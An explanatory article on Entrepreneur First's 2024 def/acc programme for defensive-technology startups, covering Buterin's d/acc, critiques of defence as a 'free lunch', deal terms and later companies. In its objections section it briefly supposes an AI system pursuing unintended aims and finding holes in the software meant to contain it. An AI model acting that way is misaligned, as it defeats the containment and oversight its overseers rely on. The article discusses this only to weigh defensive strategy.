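# Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme for defensive technology and AI safety startups

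## Entrepreneur First and the idea of defensive acceleration, to early 2024

Entrepreneurs First (EF) is a London investor that backs people before they have a company. In 2024, when it was still called Entrepreneur First, it ran a programme for founders who wanted to build protection against powerful AI, cyberattacks, pandemics and war. Matt Clifford, one of EF's two founders, called the theme def/acc, short for defensive acceleration. The idea is that the best answer to dangerous technology is often better defensive technology, built sooner. He drew on a November 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who called his own version d/acc. Buterin cared a great deal about who ends up holding power, a concern mostly missing from EF's version.

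### How EF works

Clifford and his co-founder Alice Bentinck met on their first day at the consultancy McKinsey and left two years later, in 2011, to start EF. In *A tech accelerator grows in London* (Weinberg, 2014), Bentinck said that Britain trained engineers as good as those at Stanford or MIT, but that a graduate who started a company risked looking unemployed to parents and friends. EF began as a not-for-profit with corporate sponsors, including Microsoft and KPMG, and took an option on 8% of each new company for £17,500. In its first year 30 graduates started 11 companies, together worth $50 million.

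Clifford calls EF a "talent investor". According to Sifted, EF started with people, whereas most accelerators start with ideas. In *Where innovation happens*, a 2024 a16z crypto podcast, Clifford said EF looks mainly for people leaving university or in their first five years of work. He asks 21-year-olds who have never had a job what they have done that nobody told them to do.

Those who get in receive a stipend for 12 weeks. They try one another out as co-founders and test ideas together, and at the end of this first half EF's investment committee decides which teams to back. In spring 2024, each team it backed received $125,000 for 8% of its company, according to *Entrepreneur First hosts first demo day in San Francisco after US move* (Lewin, 2024). The second half prepares teams to raise money from outside investors and ends with a demo day. Thirty-two companies pitched at the April 2024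 demo day, most of them in applied AI.

By then EF had long outgrown its beginnings as a small graduate scheme. Tech.eu's *A who's who of founders-turned-investors pump $158 million into London's Entrepreneur First* (2022) reported 120 employees and cohorts in six cities. By 2024 Clifford was listing four: London, Paris, Bangalore and New York. The $158 million was invested in EF itself, not in a fund it managed. The portfolio figures closest in date to the start of the def/acc programme come from the description of the podcast episode World of DaaS's *Matt Clifford* (2024), which credits EF with helping to create over 500 companies worth more than $10 billion. That is the value of the companies, and EF owns only part of them. The figures may also be out of date, since Silicon Republic's *Collisons join A-list backers of Entrepreneur First's $158m Series C* (2022) gave the same two totals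 more than two years earlier.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) answered a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It appeared the same month that OpenAI's board tried and failed to fire the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Unchained described that dispute as broadly between effective altruists, many of whom feared advanced AI, and "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, a more free-market camp that included Andreessen. Effective accelerationists believe that technological progress brings enormous benefits and that people should speed it up.

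Buterin agreed with a good deal of this. He pointed to a century of rising life expectancy that two world wars barely interrupted, and he thought drug regulators were far too slow. But he disagreed that speed is enough. He argued that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people pursuing profit will not pick them out. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to act, and solar panels became cheap after decades in which people worried about the climate and paid for research. He also disliked the e/acc enthusiasm for weapons, which seemed to him to depend on the dominant military power being on the right side of most conflicts, now and in future. He thought AI could be a new kind of mind that overtakes ours, rather than another invention like the printing press, and he took seriously the chance that it would kill everyone.

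People who shared that fear often wanted to put advanced AI under a single, carefully governed body. This worried Buterin almost as much, because tyrants have always been limited by their own attention and by their need for soldiers willing to obey. Cheap surveillance interpreted by AI would remove the first limit, and robot armies would remove the second. He saw the OpenAI affair as a small warning, because five board members had made a huge decision based on secret information and would not explain it.

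Buterin also ran polls on social media, asking whether people would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. The majority chose the delay in all nine cases. Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin's followers are disproportionately people who want an alternative to state-run money and so dislike central control, which means the polls are little evidence of what anyone else thinks.

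The "d" in d/acc stands for several words at once: defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. The last refers to an older idea from effective altruism, differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Buterin sorted defence into four kinds:

- **Physical defence.** He thought resilient infrastructure more underrated than missile shields, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. The Starlink satellite service, which kept Ukraine online, is one of his examples.
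- **Biological defence.** This includes air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, and open-source vaccines that local manufacturers could make and check.
- **Cyber defence.** Here reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, as when someone breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet. Hardened operating systems help, and so do zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography with which you can prove that you are a citizen of a country without revealing which one.
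- **Information defence.** Here people disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes on Twitter, which ranks corrections by whether users across the political spectrum approve of them, rather than by raw popularity.

Buterin's case for linking defensive technology to decentralisation came partly from an experiment with Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in which the public helps to direct money to shared projects. Participants could reward projects they thought useful but could not penalise any, so Buterin proposed letting them pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups are much worse at agreeing on punishments than on rewards, which is why even democratic organisations tend to leave punishment to a central board. Defensive technology reduces the need for punishment. Secure computers give governments less reason to invade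 everyone's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and quick vaccines remove the need to go after superspreaders.

His other evidence is geographical. He argued that Switzerland could give its cantons so much power partly because mountains make it hard to invade, while nothing similar developed on the open Eurasian steppe. This evidence is suggestive at best, because he picked cases that fit and did not look for mountainous regions under despotic rule.

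Buterin admitted that none of this settled what to do about superintelligent AI. One popular proposal was to have many competing AIs so that none could dominate. He doubted that the balance would last, because Ethereum had needed constant deliberate effort to stop one piece of software from running most of its network. He preferred tools that extend human thought, and eventually brain-computer interfaces. He wanted an open-source movement to lead that work instead of "closed and proprietary corporations and venture capital funds". Yet the same essay urged developers to "build profitable things", if they chose those things carefully, so an investor could find both criticism and encouragement in it.

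### Nielsen's doubts and Buterin's second essay

Nielsen liked Buterin's essay, and Clifford later recommended Nielsen's notes alongside it. Safety is often a public good that benefits even people who never paid for it, so markets supply too little of it. Nielsen's most awkward question for anyone hoping to invest in defence was how the market should change to make safety profitable, which Buterin had not said. His example was the Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. Clifford told a16z crypto that a founder succeeds only by building something valuable enough for someone else to pay for. If both are right, some of the most useful defences will never make good startups.

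Nielsen also doubted that technologies can be sorted cleanly into offensive and defensive, since most are dual use and can serve either purpose. Many states with nuclear weapons call them defensive. A group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, but that hardly makes vaccines an offensive technology. He also worried that technology gives control to the people who make it, even when the code is open, because few users have the skill or time to change it.

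A day after his first notes, he added what he called his one major concern, that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that are trivial to make once somebody knows how and powerful enough to threaten civilisation. He thought d/acc was very sensible if no such recipes exist. But if some do, he thought the only workable protection was probably never to learn them, and building better defences does not help with that.

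Buterin returned to the subject in January 2025 with *d/acc: one year later* (2025). The criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said that building defences is fine if strong AI is fifty years away, but that if it is three years away, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. He conceded that his first essay had made only vague appeals on this point, and he now proposed two measures.

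The first was legal liability for harm done with AI. It could fall on users, on the companies that deploy or develop the models, or on the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. He thought the last option was most in the spirit of d/acc. It would give owners a strong reason to secure their machines.

The second measure, in case liability proved too weak, was a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that stops it running unless three international bodies all sign off each week. Each signature would cover every machine or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own military. Buterin called both measures temporary. They would allow more time to build defences but would not replace them.

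He also added a "survive and thrive" axis, arguing that the science behind protection often serves ordinary flourishing too. For example, research on viruses that linger in the body might help with ageing. He wrote much more about paying for public goods, on the grounds that avoiding central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". That partly answers Nielsen's question, though through new kinds of collective funding rather than venture capital. The essay reviews a year of d/acc work and describes its first significant event, a day of talks at the Ethereum conference Devcon. It does not mention EF or Clifford.

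### From d/acc to def/acc

EF's programme clearly drew on Buterin's essay. When Rob Wiblin interviewed Buterin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, he told listeners that the essay had inspired EF's new programme. Clifford (2024), in *Introducing def/acc at EF*, refers readers to the essay and quotes a passage from it on choosing the direction of technology. The quotation stops mid-sentence, before Buterin says that the formula of "maximize profit" will not by itself lead to the right directions.

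One trimmed quotation is weak evidence, but it fits the rest of the post. Clifford kept Buterin's preference for defence and his belief that technology can answer the risks of technology, but did not use the word "decentralisation". He shared Buterin's interest in tools that preserve human agency and in something like Community Notes for everything. He was also interested in what governments will need against terrorists with better cyberweapons, and he supported missile defence. The post does not require companies to publish their code or to avoid becoming a central point of control. Clifford was proposing a theme for a cohort of startups in which EF might buy shares, whereas Buterin had offered a philosophy to a wider audience, including cryptographers and public health campaigners.

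In his second essay, Buterin rejected defensive acceleration without the decentralised and democratic part, because danger often comes from the centre. His extreme example was universal surveillance, which nobody at EF was proposing. His milder one was closed-source biotechnology that resists public scrutiny, a description that could easily fit an ordinary venture-backed biodefence company. Clifford did not make decentralisation a test for def/acc companies, though he is no enthusiast for central power in general. In a later interview, Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, he credited the economist Friedrich Hayek with much of his appreciation for bottom-up action, tempered by other writers' warnings about private power.

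Clifford himself came to the idea through his work in government. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British funder of ambitious science, since 2022. He writes on his website that in 2023 he led the design work for the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. He then took a sabbatical from EF to represent the Prime Minister in preparing the AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park that November. The job lasted ten weeks, plus two for the handover, and took him to Beijing, where he found officials and researchers more willing to talk than he had expected. According to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, his critics told the Financial Times in 2024 that an unelected investor preoccupied with AI safety had too much influence over policy.

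Clifford returned to EF as chair, having handed the chief executive's post to Bentinck after 12 years, which left him more time for founders. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview from early 2024, he still expected AI to require a great deal of governments. But his time in the civil service had also made him appreciate equity, because shared ownership gets people to work together and officials have to do without it. He said starting a company was by far the most flexible and scalable outlet for most ambitious people. Clifford recalls that when he returned to EF, he asked himself what he could do from the private sector to help AI turn out well, and decided to help people start defensive AI companies.

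## The 2024 programme: its case, terms and participants

Clifford announced the programme on 20 May 2024 in a short essay that made the case for defensive technology and advertised places. He argued that almost everything people value comes from scientific and technological progress, but that progress sometimes creates dangerous capabilities too. His example was Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War*, which left him wondering how to make sure that nothing in it ever happens. He saw two broad options, which were to "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating the dangerous technology, or to "strengthen the shield" by building better defences. Clifford, who had just spent much of a year helping the British government with AI safety, did not call regulation useless. He claimed that better defensive technology is "close to a free lunch" whatever you believe about regulation or popular movements.

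Most of the argument rests on that last claim. People disagree fiercely about regulating AI, but if defence is a good idea on everyone's assumptions, founders can start work before that disagreement is settled. To be a free lunch, though, defence must not only be useful but also require few resources and leave nothing else worse off.

The two options also leave out requiring people to buy defensive technology. Cars had seat belts for years before laws got most drivers to wear them. Rules on software security or indoor air could similarly increase demand for defensive startups' products, so some of Clifford's founders might have good reason to want more regulation.

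He gave applicants five questions to think about:

- What technologies would help a world with millions or billions of capable AI agents go well?
- What will governments need in order to fight terrorists and others whose cyberweapons may be much stronger than today's?
- How can people keep a shared sense of reality when others are trying to deceive them?
- What could preserve or increase human agency once AI is powerful?
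- What would prevent, detect or limit another pandemic, whether natural or engineered?

The question about AI agents excludes very little. A company that checks what agents are doing would fit, and perhaps so would one that gives them bank accounts. The essay contains no test for which of these counts as defence, so Clifford presumably had to decide.

### Objections to the free lunch

Nielsen's doubts about dual use apply to several of these questions. Software that searches a bank's code for flaws works equally well for the bank and a thief. Tools that help a government track terrorists can also help it track its critics.

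The best reply is that it matters who gets the tool first. If the bank finds and fixes the flaw first, the thief can run the same software and find nothing. Some defences, such as air filters, also have almost no offensive use. An investor could avoid much of the problem by choosing companies carefully and making sure they sell to defenders first.

This assumes that defenders act quickly, and Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, argued that they do not. Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. An attacker with AI can write, test and launch "n-day" exploits, which use flaws that are already public, against tens of thousands of targets over lunch. In many cases a fix exists but nobody has installed it, so inventing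 more defences does not help much. A startup selling to the airport may also have to get past a change advisory board, a vendor risk assessment and next year's budget, while the attacker needs no such approval.

One could answer that slow installation is itself a gap in the market, and that a product that protected old machines automatically would fit def/acc very well. Ellis's point still considerably weakens the idea that defence is a free lunch, because somebody has to pay for defences, install them and maintain them, while an attacker only has to find the places where nobody did.

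Clifford's own example of missile defence is probably his worst. He wrote that Jacobsen's book would end happily after a few pages if missile defence were better, but nuclear powers avoid attacking one another largely because they expect retaliation, and missile defence weakens retaliation.

To illustrate the problem, suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that stops 90% of incoming warheads. If the rival attacks with everything, 100 warheads still land. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 of the rival's warheads on the ground, the rival can fire back only 100, and only 10 land. That is still horrific, but a reckless leader might accept 10 where almost nobody would accept 100. The rival can foresee this, and its obvious responses are to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union took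 the problem seriously enough to limit their missile defences by treaty in 1972.

Clifford may well be right about Jacobsen's book. Its war begins with a single North Korean missile that American interceptors fail to stop, and a shield against a country with few missiles need not threaten Russia, which has thousands of warheads. But it would be difficult to persuade Russia that the shield will stay small. None of this affected the programme much, because EF's money could not build a national missile shield and none of the five questions mentions nuclear weapons. It does show that a defence can provoke the other side into something worse, though this is much less of a problem with air filters because nobody feels threatened by them.

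Another difficulty is that Clifford wrote mostly about people misusing AI. Many AI safety researchers worry at least as much that an AI system will pursue aims its makers never intended. Defences outside such a system could fail badly against it. If it is better at hacking than any person, it is presumably also better at finding holes in the software meant to contain it. By the time such a system exists, AI may also be running many of the defences, and the attacking and defending systems could be copies of the same model.

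The reply is that an AI system with bad aims still has to act through computers, laboratories, bank accounts and people. Secure computers and fast vaccines would limit what it could do, even if nobody understood its aims. A specialist whom Wiblin interviewed about AI and biological threats gave this some support. He ranked defensive acceleration as more robust than restricting access to AI models or building guardrails into them. He thought the guardrails were better than ever but would probably not hold in the long run.

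Prince and Josh make the same reply in *Hacking away at p doom*, their account of a hackathon they ran as interns at EF after the cohort. They want a "Swiss cheese" model of defence against AI risk, in which every layer has holes but the layers together stop most threats. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. But an intelligent opponent would look for places where the holes line up, so more attacks would get through, possibly far more against the kind of AI that people fear most.

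Founders could also work on the AI systems themselves instead of on the world around them. The question about AI agents allows for this, and Microsoft, which sponsored the cohort, listed "better AI safeguards" among the things the cohort's companies might build. So the objection is a stronger argument against the shield metaphor than against the programme.

Of the five questions, the one about pandemics is least affected by these objections. Many of the defences are hard to misuse, threaten nobody, and work against a virus no matter who or what released it. However, the people who build them capture very little of their value, as Nielsen said of the Covid-19 vaccine makers, and this is a drawback when the funding comes from an investor seeking a return.

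### What EF offered and what it took

Clifford offered EF's usual deal with a few changes. In exchange for the 12-week stipend, EF got an option to invest at the end. Clifford did not say how large the stipend was, but *Do I need a visa?*, a more recent Entrepreneurs First page for London applicants, puts it at £6,000. Participants who don't form a company, or whom EF decides not to fund, keep the stipend and owe nothing. EF estimates that about 80% of participants find a co-founder and settle on an idea within eight weeks.

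Teams that the investment committee backed were to get the usual $125,000 for 8% of the company, plus another $125,000 through an "MFN SAFE". A SAFE is a contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round. MFN, short for "most favoured nation", means the holder can take any better terms the company gives to later SAFE investors. The teams were then to spend 12 weeks preparing for a seed round, a startup's first sizeable sale of shares to outside investors.

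Four days after Clifford's essay, *Updating our global pre-seed investment offer to up to $250k* (Bentinck, 2024) set out the terms for all of EF's 2024 companies. The second $125,000 came from another investor, Transpose Platform, and was open only to founders who incorporated in Delaware and moved to San Francisco for the second half of the programme. The move was optional, as Clifford had said, but staying in London apparently halved the money. This seems awkward for a programme about defence, because a company hoping to sell to the British government might have good reasons to stay British.

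Paying $125,000 for 8% values a company at about $1.56 million. EF's eventual stake depends on what the company raises next. Suppose a company takes both payments and then raises $1 million from other investors on SAFEs with a $10 million post-money cap. Under the cap, these investors will receive shares as if the whole company, including all the SAFEs, were worth no more than $10 million, so their $1 million becomes 10%. The MFN SAFE copies the cap, so its $125,000 becomes 1.25%.

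According to EF, its stake stays at 8% until the startup next sells ordinary investment shares at a fixed price. Other SAFEs and staff share options issued before then dilute the founders instead. EF and Transpose together hold 9.25% at this point.

Entrepreneurs First's *Illustrative cap tables* includes an example of a later funding round, in which new investors put $10 million into a company valued at $40 million before the investment. They get a fifth of the company, and everyone else's share shrinks by a fifth. The example leaves out any extra shares that the company sets aside for staff at that round.

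| Holder | Just before the $10 million round | Just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | 80.75% | 64.6% |
| Investors on the invented SAFEs | 10% | 8% |
| EF's $125,000 | 8% | 6.4% |
| The MFN SAFE's $125,000 | 1.25% | 1% |
| New investors | none | 20% |

Without the MFN clause, the second $125,000 would convert at the $40 million valuation and initially buy about 0.3% of the company instead of 1.25%. Even with the clause, the second $125,000 is a much better deal for founders than the first, for which they give up 8%.

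These percentages also show why EF wants companies that can grow very large. Suppose it invests $125,000 in each of 20 companies and 19 of them fail. With a 6.4% stake, EF would recover its $2.5 million only if the survivor sold for about $39 million, before counting stipends, salaries and dilution from later rounds. A useful safety tool with a dozen possible customers may never be worth that much.

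EF usually recruits people before they have a company, but Clifford was open to taking a very small number of teams that were already building. They would go through the same programme but get the investment at the start. The valuation seems to have been the same $1.56 million, so the offer probably suited teams with little to show so far, since a company with paying customers could reasonably hope for more.

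### Timetable, advisers and cloud credits

Clifford and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an EF backer, were to launch the programme at an event in London on 30 May, ten days after the essay. Applications had an early deadline of 12 June and a final one of 17 July, with places filling up in the meantime, and the last date for joining was 2 September. If the cohort kept to EF's usual schedule, the investment committee made its decisions in late November and the second half finished around February 2025.

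Besides Hoffman, Clifford named five people who had agreed to get involved:

- Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google
- Kate Bingham, who had chaired the UK Vaccine Taskforce
- Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic
- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND and a former US national security official
- Patrick Vallance, the British government's former chief scientific adviser

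The list is impressive, and useful for startups whose most likely customers include governments. Nobody on it is known mainly for cybersecurity, which is odd given how prominent the subject is in the essay. It is also unclear how much time any of them gave, since "agreed to get involved" could mean months of advice or one talk.

Clifford also promised to run the programme himself and advise every team that EF funded, though he had plenty of other work. In September 2024 TIME described him as vice-chair of the UK AI Safety Institute's advisory board and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He writes that the government also asked him that year to create its AI Action Plan.

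He had help from James Richards of EF, whom Microsoft named as the contact for anyone wanting to join or support future def/acc cohorts. Richards's exact job in 2024 is unclear. Prince and Josh describe him as Prince's mentor during the internship and credit him with explaining EF's view of what makes a good founder. The mention of future cohorts suggests EF was at least open to running more, but Clifford's website describes only the 2024 cohort.

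Microsoft, which had sponsored EF when it was a not-for-profit, became the cohort's exclusive cloud partner. It offered up to $350,000 in credits for its Azure cloud computing service, though the wording leaves it unclear whether that amount was for each startup or shared among them. If it was for each startup, the credits were worth nearly three times EF's own $125,000, but founders could not use them to pay salaries. The credits covered specialised chips for training AI models and access to models from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. They would have been very valuable to a team building AI software, but much less so to one working on air filters.

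Microsoft also described def/acc a little differently from Clifford, saying the cohort's work would help preserve "democratic values and open institutions". That phrase is closer to Buterin's language than anything in the launch essay.

### Who took part

Clifford said only that the cohort would be small. That presumably means fewer than 50 people, since EF told TechRound in an undated interview that its European and Asian programmes had between 50 and 100 each. No exact number, list of members or participant's account of the programme appears to be public, so it is hard to say how closely the programme followed the plan in the essay.

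People from other EF cohorts have written about their experiences. *Insights from doing Entrepreneur First (EF)*, by notsureifobvious, who joined the London cohort of winter 2023, attributes 99% of the programme's value to finding a co-founder in two months without financial risk. Notsureifobvious did not find one. Castillo found a co-founder, as described in *My Experience at Entrepreneur First*, but the investment committee turned the pair down after three months.

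Finding a co-founder may have been easier in the def/acc cohort because everyone arrived with a shared interest, but a small cohort gives people fewer partners to choose from. Each person in a group of 20 has 19 possible co-founders, compared with 74 in a group of 75, and some of those 19 will want to work on different problems, such as vaccines rather than software. Teams that had already formed when they arrived did not need to search for co-founders.

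## Companies and people since the cohort, 2025 to 2026

The def/acc cohort produced companies, but there seems to be no public record of which ones. Prince and Josh write that it created companies building defensive technologies, but do not name any. Clifford's website mentions the programme and lists nine companies that EF has funded, including the financial assistant Cleo and the voice AI company PolyAI, but does not connect any of them to def/acc. EF dates one of the nine, the healthcare messaging company Accurx, to 2016.

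There may be only a handful of companies to find. If the cohort had 30 people and 80% of them found a co-founder, as EF estimates for its programmes in general, there would have been 12 teams. If the investment committee backed half of those, there would have been six companies. Some of the six would probably have closed or switched to another idea by now, and others might still be working in secret.

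Two EF companies, Asymmetric Security and Sefira AI, fit the def/acc cohort's theme and roughly fit its dates, but neither has a documented link to it. Asymmetric Security investigates cyberattacks, and Sefira AI protects applications built on generative AI.

### Asymmetric Security

Asymmetric uses AI to investigate break-ins to companies' computer systems. One founder, Alexis Carlier, was on the early team of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank that was studying advanced AI before ChatGPT existed. He was then an AI security fellow at RAND, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The other founder, Zainab Ali Majid, spent more than five years at the investigations firm Stroz Friedberg. Her MATS profile lists the Cambridge Analytica scandal among her cases. She has also published research on testing AI systems' cybersecurity skills.

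Asymmetric Security launched publicly in January 2026 with $4.2 million in pre-seed funding. According to Arghire's *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding*, Susa Ventures led the round, and Halcyon Ventures, Overlook Ventures and some individuals joined. MEXC's *Asymmetric Security Launches with $4.2M to Shrink Cyber Forensic Costs by 10x* lists Clifford among the individuals, along with Charlie Songhurst, who has also invested in EF.

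The company may have come from the def/acc cohort, but the evidence is inconclusive. EF lists it as founded in 2025, and a team that met in London in September 2024 and got EF's money at the end of November could easily have registered its company in the new year. It has offices in London and San Francisco. It is missing from EF's list for the October 2025 demo day, so it probably went through EF before then, unless it skipped the event. Clifford, who had promised to advise every def/acc team, invested his own money in it. But an ordinary London cohort in early 2025 would explain nearly all of this equally well. Neither EF's page about the company nor its own job advertisement mentions the programme, which is a little surprising if it started there, since a security company would have good reason to advertise the connection.

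Asymmetric began with business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a company email account, often to divert a payment. According to a sponsored article on VentureBeat, which cites the FBI for the loss figure, these attacks caused over $55 billion in losses in a decade, and investigations usually take seven to ten days because someone has to read through large volumes of logs and email headers to find out how the attacker got in.

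Asymmetric's software collects records from the victim's email, login service and cloud applications, and uses them to build a timeline of the attack. The timeline might show a login from an unfamiliar country, followed by a new email rule that hides replies from the finance department. The software also recommends what to fix. Human investigators check the findings and decide the difficult cases.

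The humans are needed because models make mistakes. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI-Pilled Cyber Defense*, a podcast interview with Carlier from early 2026, the host puts the accuracy of off-the-shelf models at 90% on many investigative tasks. If an investigation depends on ten such tasks and the mistakes are independent, a model would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. At 99% accuracy, it would do so about 90% of the time. A single mistake could mean telling a company that an attacker has gone when the attacker is still reading its email. Models have improved a great deal since the interview, so the 90% figure is probably out of date.

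Asymmetric's claims about savings do not quite match. EF advertises the company's investigations at half what other firms charge, while according to the launch publicity, costs fall tenfold. Both could be true if Asymmetric's own costs fall tenfold and it keeps much of the saving, but there seems to be no independent measurement of either figure.

Still, this is a sensible first product. Asymmetric finds customers with help from insurers, and a company that has just lost money to a fraudster already knows the problem is real. The customer does not have to replace its old machines before Asymmetric can be useful, which avoids much of what Ellis complained about. Nielsen's worry about markets also applies less here, since the victim gets most of the benefit and has a reason to pay for it. The drawback is that this kind of defence arrives after the break-in, when the money may already be gone,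 although it can still limit the damage and help to prevent a repeat.

Carlier's larger plan depends on AI getting much better. Companies mostly investigate in depth during emergencies, because experts are few and expensive. If AI could do everything a remote worker does, which is roughly what Carlier means by artificial general intelligence (AGI), there would be enough labour to investigate all the time. A company could then look for intruders who had not set off any alarm, such as state-backed spies stealing research or North Korean operatives who get hired as remote staff. Carlier told the podcast that his company would still be valuable if he is wrong about AGI, but "way less valuable".

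On the dual-use problem, he argues that teaching AI to investigate may help defenders much more than attackers, because people who specialise in these investigations do not tend to become outstanding hackers. He thinks AI models now improve mainly at tasks they can practise with a checkable answer, such as coding and mathematics. If so, someone who builds good practice material for investigators can influence which skills improve first.

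This is probably right up to a point. But human investigators may be mediocre hackers because they spent their careers on something else, whereas a model could be trained in both. A model that can identify the traces intruders leave would also help an intruder avoid leaving them. Even so, investigation seems a safer skill to teach than finding flaws in software, because it does much less to help an attacker get in.

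Asymmetric Security's training scenarios and evaluations (tests of what a model can do) could become a second business. In *Founding Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from March, the company claimed that its platform had already helped respond to hundreds of attacks. It was using that experience to create the scenarios and evaluations for itself and for leading AI labs. Existing tests of cyber defence are often unrealistic because most of the relevant data is private. In MATS's *Alexis Carlier, Zainab Ali Majid*, the founders invite trainee researchers to help build better tests from Asymmetric's cases.

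So an investigation that one customer pays for can also produce a test that is very hard for anyone else to make. That would be a good way to fund something with wider benefits through the market, provided customers let Asymmetric use their data. The advertisement does not say whether any lab is paying for the tests yet. Asymmetric's other long-term plans are to investigate ransomware, disloyal staff and attacks by governments.

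### Sefira, Watertight and the demo days

Entrepreneur First lists Sefira AI as founded there in 2024. In less than three months, its founders built a working demonstration with a dozen security filters. Such filters generally check an AI model's inputs and outputs, for example to stop someone from tricking a customer service bot into revealing other people's data.

One founder, Romain Laurent, had created the effective altruism club at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. The other, Vincent Pierre Wei Yuan, had led an AI product for preventing data leaks at the security company Proofpoint. They would have suited the def/acc cohort, but they studied in France and Switzerland and could just as easily have met in one of EF's Paris cohorts.

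Watertight AI pitched at EF's October 2025 demo day, more than a year after the def/acc participants started, so it almost certainly belongs to a later cohort. It tests the safety of "human-out-of-the-loop" agents, which are AI systems that act without a person's approval, and its first pilot was with Anthropic. Its work is close to the first question Clifford gave def/acc applicants, which was how a world with millions of agents could go well. A pilot is only a trial, though, and several companies at the same event already had hundreds of thousands of dollars in annual revenue. Watertight will have very few possible customers if only AI labs want these tests, but it would have far more if every business that lets agents handle its money or code wanted them too.

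Entrepreneur First listed 22 companies for that demo day, and only one, Watertight, or about 5%, is clearly defensive. Including vizco, which helps law firms use AI safely with private data, raises the share to 9%. Others were building an autopilot for food processors, a voice assistant for farmers and an AI companion that texts its users. The main theme was young founders bringing AI to long-established industries, according to TBPN Digest's *Entrepreneur First's Alice Bentinck on finding pre-idea founders and running demo day* (2025). Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had agreed to help with def/acc, gave the keynote and opened with existential risk, though almost none of the companies had anything to do with it.

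The share was lower still in April 2026, when EF listed 17 companies, none of which works mainly on AI safety, cybersecurity or pandemics. EF did advertise "defense" as a theme in its notice for guests. This probably refers to Helicon, which makes carbon fibre for drones and had $18.5 million in signed letters of intent from drone companies. Helicon's work is defence in the sense of the defence industry, but it does not obviously count as def/acc, because an army can use drones to attack as well as to defend.

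EF's funding news shows a similar pattern. None of the 19 companies in Entrepreneur First's *2025-Q3 Portfolio News* (2025) is mainly an AI safety or biosecurity company. They make things like light-powered computer chips, low-emission coffee and robots that clean ships. This is weaker evidence than the demo days, because many of the companies are older than the programme, and a def/acc company that raised no money that quarter would probably not appear.

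None of this counts against the 2024 cohort, since people in EF's ordinary cohorts choose their own ideas and most don't choose defensive technology. It suggests that EF has to recruit people specifically to start defensive companies if it wants many of them.

### Whether EF repeated the programme

EF does not seem to have run a second def/acc cohort or a successor programme, although Microsoft mentioned future cohorts. Prince and Josh organised their AI security hackathon at EF in 2025, but they started without permission and got most of the funding from elsewhere, so AI security was hardly an official priority by then.

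A lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. EF raised $200 million in March 2026, at a valuation of $1.3 billion. *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise* (Lewin, 2026) reports that $130 million of this was for EF itself rather than for the fund that invests in startups. The other $70 million would cover 280 investments at EF's current rate of $250,000 per team. A cohort that funded six companies would cost $1.5 million in investments, plus stipends and staff. The investors in EF's round included Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt, who had lent their names to def/acc in 2024.

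EF's figures for its growth need some caution. Lewin reports that its portfolio grew from $3 billion at its last fundraising in 2022 to more than $16 billion, but Silicon Republic's report on that fundraising put the portfolio at over $10 billion. The increase was therefore either more than fivefold or about 60%, unless the two earlier figures measure different things. Entrepreneurs First dates the $3 billion to 2021, which might explain part of the gap. EF had not sold any of its holdings by March 2026, so all of these are paper valuations.

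EF has also moved its centre to San Francisco. In 2024 def/acc teams could stay in London, but EF now has all its companies incorporate in the United States and expects them to build from San Francisco once it has invested. This suits a company like Watertight, whose first customer is there. It would be much less suitable for a company that wanted to supply the British health service or armed forces, since governments often prefer domestic suppliers for sensitive work. Bentinck told Lewin that American customers move "in hours and days, not weeks and months", but the British and American governments are generally seen as slower.

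The more likely reason is that the programme depended heavily on Clifford, who was increasingly busy elsewhere. He advised the Prime Minister on AI from Downing Street until summer 2025. De la Maza reported in *Matt Clifford Steps Down from EF Executive Role* that Clifford became EF's non-executive chair in April 2026, working one day a week. He was to focus on EF's most promising AI companies and Britain's technological independence. That September he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and he remains EF's non-executive chair.

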